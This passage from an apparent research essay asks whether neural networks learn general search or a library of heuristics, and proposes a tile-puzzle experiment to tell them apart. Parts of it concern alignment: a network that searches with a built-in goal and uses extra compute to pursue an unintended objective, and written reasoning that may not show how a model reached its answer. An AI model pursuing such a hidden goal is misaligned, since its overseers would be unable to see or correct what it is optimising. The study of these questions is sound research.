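The distinction matters for alignment because it changes where researchers should look for an objective. Part of the objective may be in the prompt or the model's notes, where a person can read it. But the rules for proposing and judging candidates are still in the parameters, and they could favour an unintended goal at every step.

Some evidence suggests that recent progress has come largely from written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning, measured by how long people take, has doubled roughly once a year. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could reason in writing, found a doubling every 182 days. Over two years, task length would grow about fourfold at the first rate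 and sixteenfold at the second. Redwood attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. However, the two trends come from different sets of tasks, and Redwood's includes some questions that only require recalling a fact.

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that training on diverse and difficult examples has helped models gain from longer reasoning in competition mathematics, medicine and programming. That would fit the argument that diversity favours search, but the examples were also difficult, so it is unclear which property mattered.

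A language model can also use run-time compute for repeated attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the usual scaling law for training with a formula for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Across eight tasks, the best use of compute shifted towards small models trained on much more text than usual for their size. A model half as large can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of two will succeed 51% of the time, so the larger model must succeed more often than that in a single attempt to do better. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the right answer.

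The text a model writes doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a mixture of step-by-step calculation, shortcuts that run in parallel and occasional justifications after the fact. In some experiments, models solved complex problems while writing only dots. The presence or absence of trial and error in the text is therefore weak evidence of whether the model searched for its answer.

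Search can also move back inside the network. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that carries intermediate results forward as internal numbers instead of words. They decoded its preferred answer to multiple-choice questions at every step. The model first spread probability over several options, then came to favour one, and in 32% of cases switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, the first phase became 54% shorter.

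The length of the process therefore depended on the alternatives, as the definition of search requires. But the questions came with a short list of candidate answers, so the model didn't have to construct any. Researchers have also found planning inside chess and Sokoban networks. Given both findings, it is unsafe to assume that everything inside a reasoning model is heuristic just because the model also reasons in writing.

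### What loss curves can't show

Measuring run-time steps and new goals takes much more work than plotting a model's loss against its size. Loss curves are available for many models, but they can't show which picture is right, because quite different collections of skills can produce almost the same curve.

In his January 2026 essay on the quantization model, Michaud considers a network that fails to learn one in every M skills, however large it becomes. The skills it does learn still follow the same power law, so its loss falls with the same exponent as that of a network that learns them all, but levels out at a higher floor.

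The effect is easy to calculate if the network misses every Mth skill in order of frequency. Suppose the skill of rank k is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), as before, and the network has worked through the first n ranks. Its excess loss is then proportional to

S/M^(1+a) + (1 − 1/M) × n^−a/a

where S is the sum of 1/k^(1+a) over all skills. The first term is the floor and doesn't depend on n. The second is the familiar power law, reduced slightly because some of the remaining skills are ones the network would never learn anyway. With a = 0.34 and M = 10, the share of the original excess loss that remains is as follows.

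| Ranks covered | Complete library | Every tenth skill missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| 1 million | 0.76% | 5.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.07% | 4.6% |

The difference is obvious in the table because the true minimum is zero. In practice, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so researchers estimate it as a constant when they fit a scaling curve. The floor from the missing skills would become part of that constant, and the fitted curve would not show whether those skills were the ones that need search.

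A network that did learn to search might be just as hard to spot. Suppose search solved 20% of the examples that the library didn't cover, at every network size. The excess loss would be 20% lower, with the same exponent. A library with 1.9 times as many skills would have the same effect when a is 0.34. A researcher couldn't tell from the loss alone whether the network had learned one general procedure or almost doubled its library.

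### Rare mechanisms and hard ones

The missing-skills calculation raises the question of which skills large models fail to learn. Michaud distinguishes mechanisms that are rare and sparse from those that are common but hard to learn. A rare mechanism, such as one for recalling a village's name or applying an unusual grammar rule, affects very few inputs, so a network may lack it simply because it hasn't seen enough examples. A common mechanism, perhaps a general way to check and correct one's work, would help on many inputs, but gradient descent may have trouble finding it.

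Scaling up data and parameters steadily adds rare mechanisms, but a mechanism that is hard to learn may stay missing at every model size. Because such a mechanism would be useful so often, its absence could raise the error floor considerably.

Michaud guesses that pretraining a model to predict large amounts of text mostly adds rare mechanisms, and that reinforcement learning adds common ones that pretraining failed to produce. If he is right, scaling studies of pretrained models would mainly measure the growth of a library, even if later training made the model search. The ability to combine known skills is plausibly one of these common mechanisms, since a model that failed to learn it by imitation did learn it through reinforcement learning on pairs of functions.

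Chess offers a small test of the guess. Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network that had learned to imitate a tree search and trained it further by self-play without search. After about 2,000 steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength was about the same or slightly higher. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the winning move had been its second choice. Further training corrected some of these near misses but recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

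The researchers suspect that the training weakened the preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues had found in the later layers of a related network. A single such preference affects many positions, so adjusting it fits Michaud's idea of a common mechanism. But the training seems to have reordered moves the network already rated as promising, without helping it find new ones. Another network, trained only on puzzles, made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games. Doing better on problems that seem to need search is therefore not enough to show that a network has become better at searching in general.

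### An experiment with fixed skills

A direct test would fix the basic skills and vary everything else separately. For example, a puzzle could show a row of coloured tiles and the number of points each colour is worth. The network would have to choose, in order, four of ten operations, such as swapping the two ends or turning every red tile blue, so that the final row scores as many points as possible.

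There are only 10,000 possible sequences, so a short program can find the best one for every puzzle. Researchers would keep only the puzzles with a single best sequence, so that a network couldn't substitute a familiar sequence for a new one. They would first train every network on the ten operations until it could carry out each one reliably. Later differences between networks would come from how they choose and combine the operations.

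The main training would vary four things:

- **The number of combinations.** The best answers would come from 30, 300 or 3,000 different sequences. One series of networks would see the same total number of puzzles in each case, and another would see the same average number per sequence.
- **The frequency exponent.** The sequences would be equally common in some runs and follow Zipfian distributions with exponents of 1 and 2 in others.
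- **The size of the network.** Four sizes would be enough to estimate how many parameters a given accuracy requires as the number of combinations grows.
- **The number of run-time steps.** A looped network could pass through the same layers between four and 64 times, and researchers could change this number at test time without training a new network.

Three combination counts, three exponents and four sizes make 36 networks. Two series with three random seeds each bring the total to 216, close to the number Jones trained for the Hex study in about 500 GPU hours. The compute needed would depend on the sizes chosen, but small networks would be enough for a first attempt.

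One test would use puzzles whose best sequence never appeared in training. Some of these sequences should be left out at random, and others systematically, such as every sequence with a particular operation in second place. If the number of parameters needed for 95% accuracy rose in proportion to the number of combinations, the networks would probably be storing separate answers. If it levelled off, either a library or search could be responsible, and the effect of extra passes would help distinguish them.

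Another test would swap the goal. In training, red tiles would always be worth more than blue ones. The test would use the same rows but make blue worth more than red, and the input would state the new point values. Researchers would score each answer under both the new and the old values.

| Effect of extra passes on the swapped puzzles | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The new score rises | Search that takes the goal from the input |
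| The old score rises and the new one doesn't | Search with a built-in goal |
| Neither score changes | Heuristics, or search that has already finished |

The middle result would matter most to alignment researchers, because such a network would use extra compute to pursue the wrong objective more effectively. A test that recorded only the new score would not distinguish this network from one that doesn't search at all.

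Finally, researchers could train simple classifiers on the network's activations to check whether it represents the rows that would result from sequences it didn't choose, along with their scores. They could then raise the internal score of a rejected sequence. If the network switched to that sequence across many puzzles and goals, it would have been comparing alternatives. If the classifiers found only the chosen sequence, even after 64 passes, a library would be the better explanation, though they might have missed a search represented in another form.
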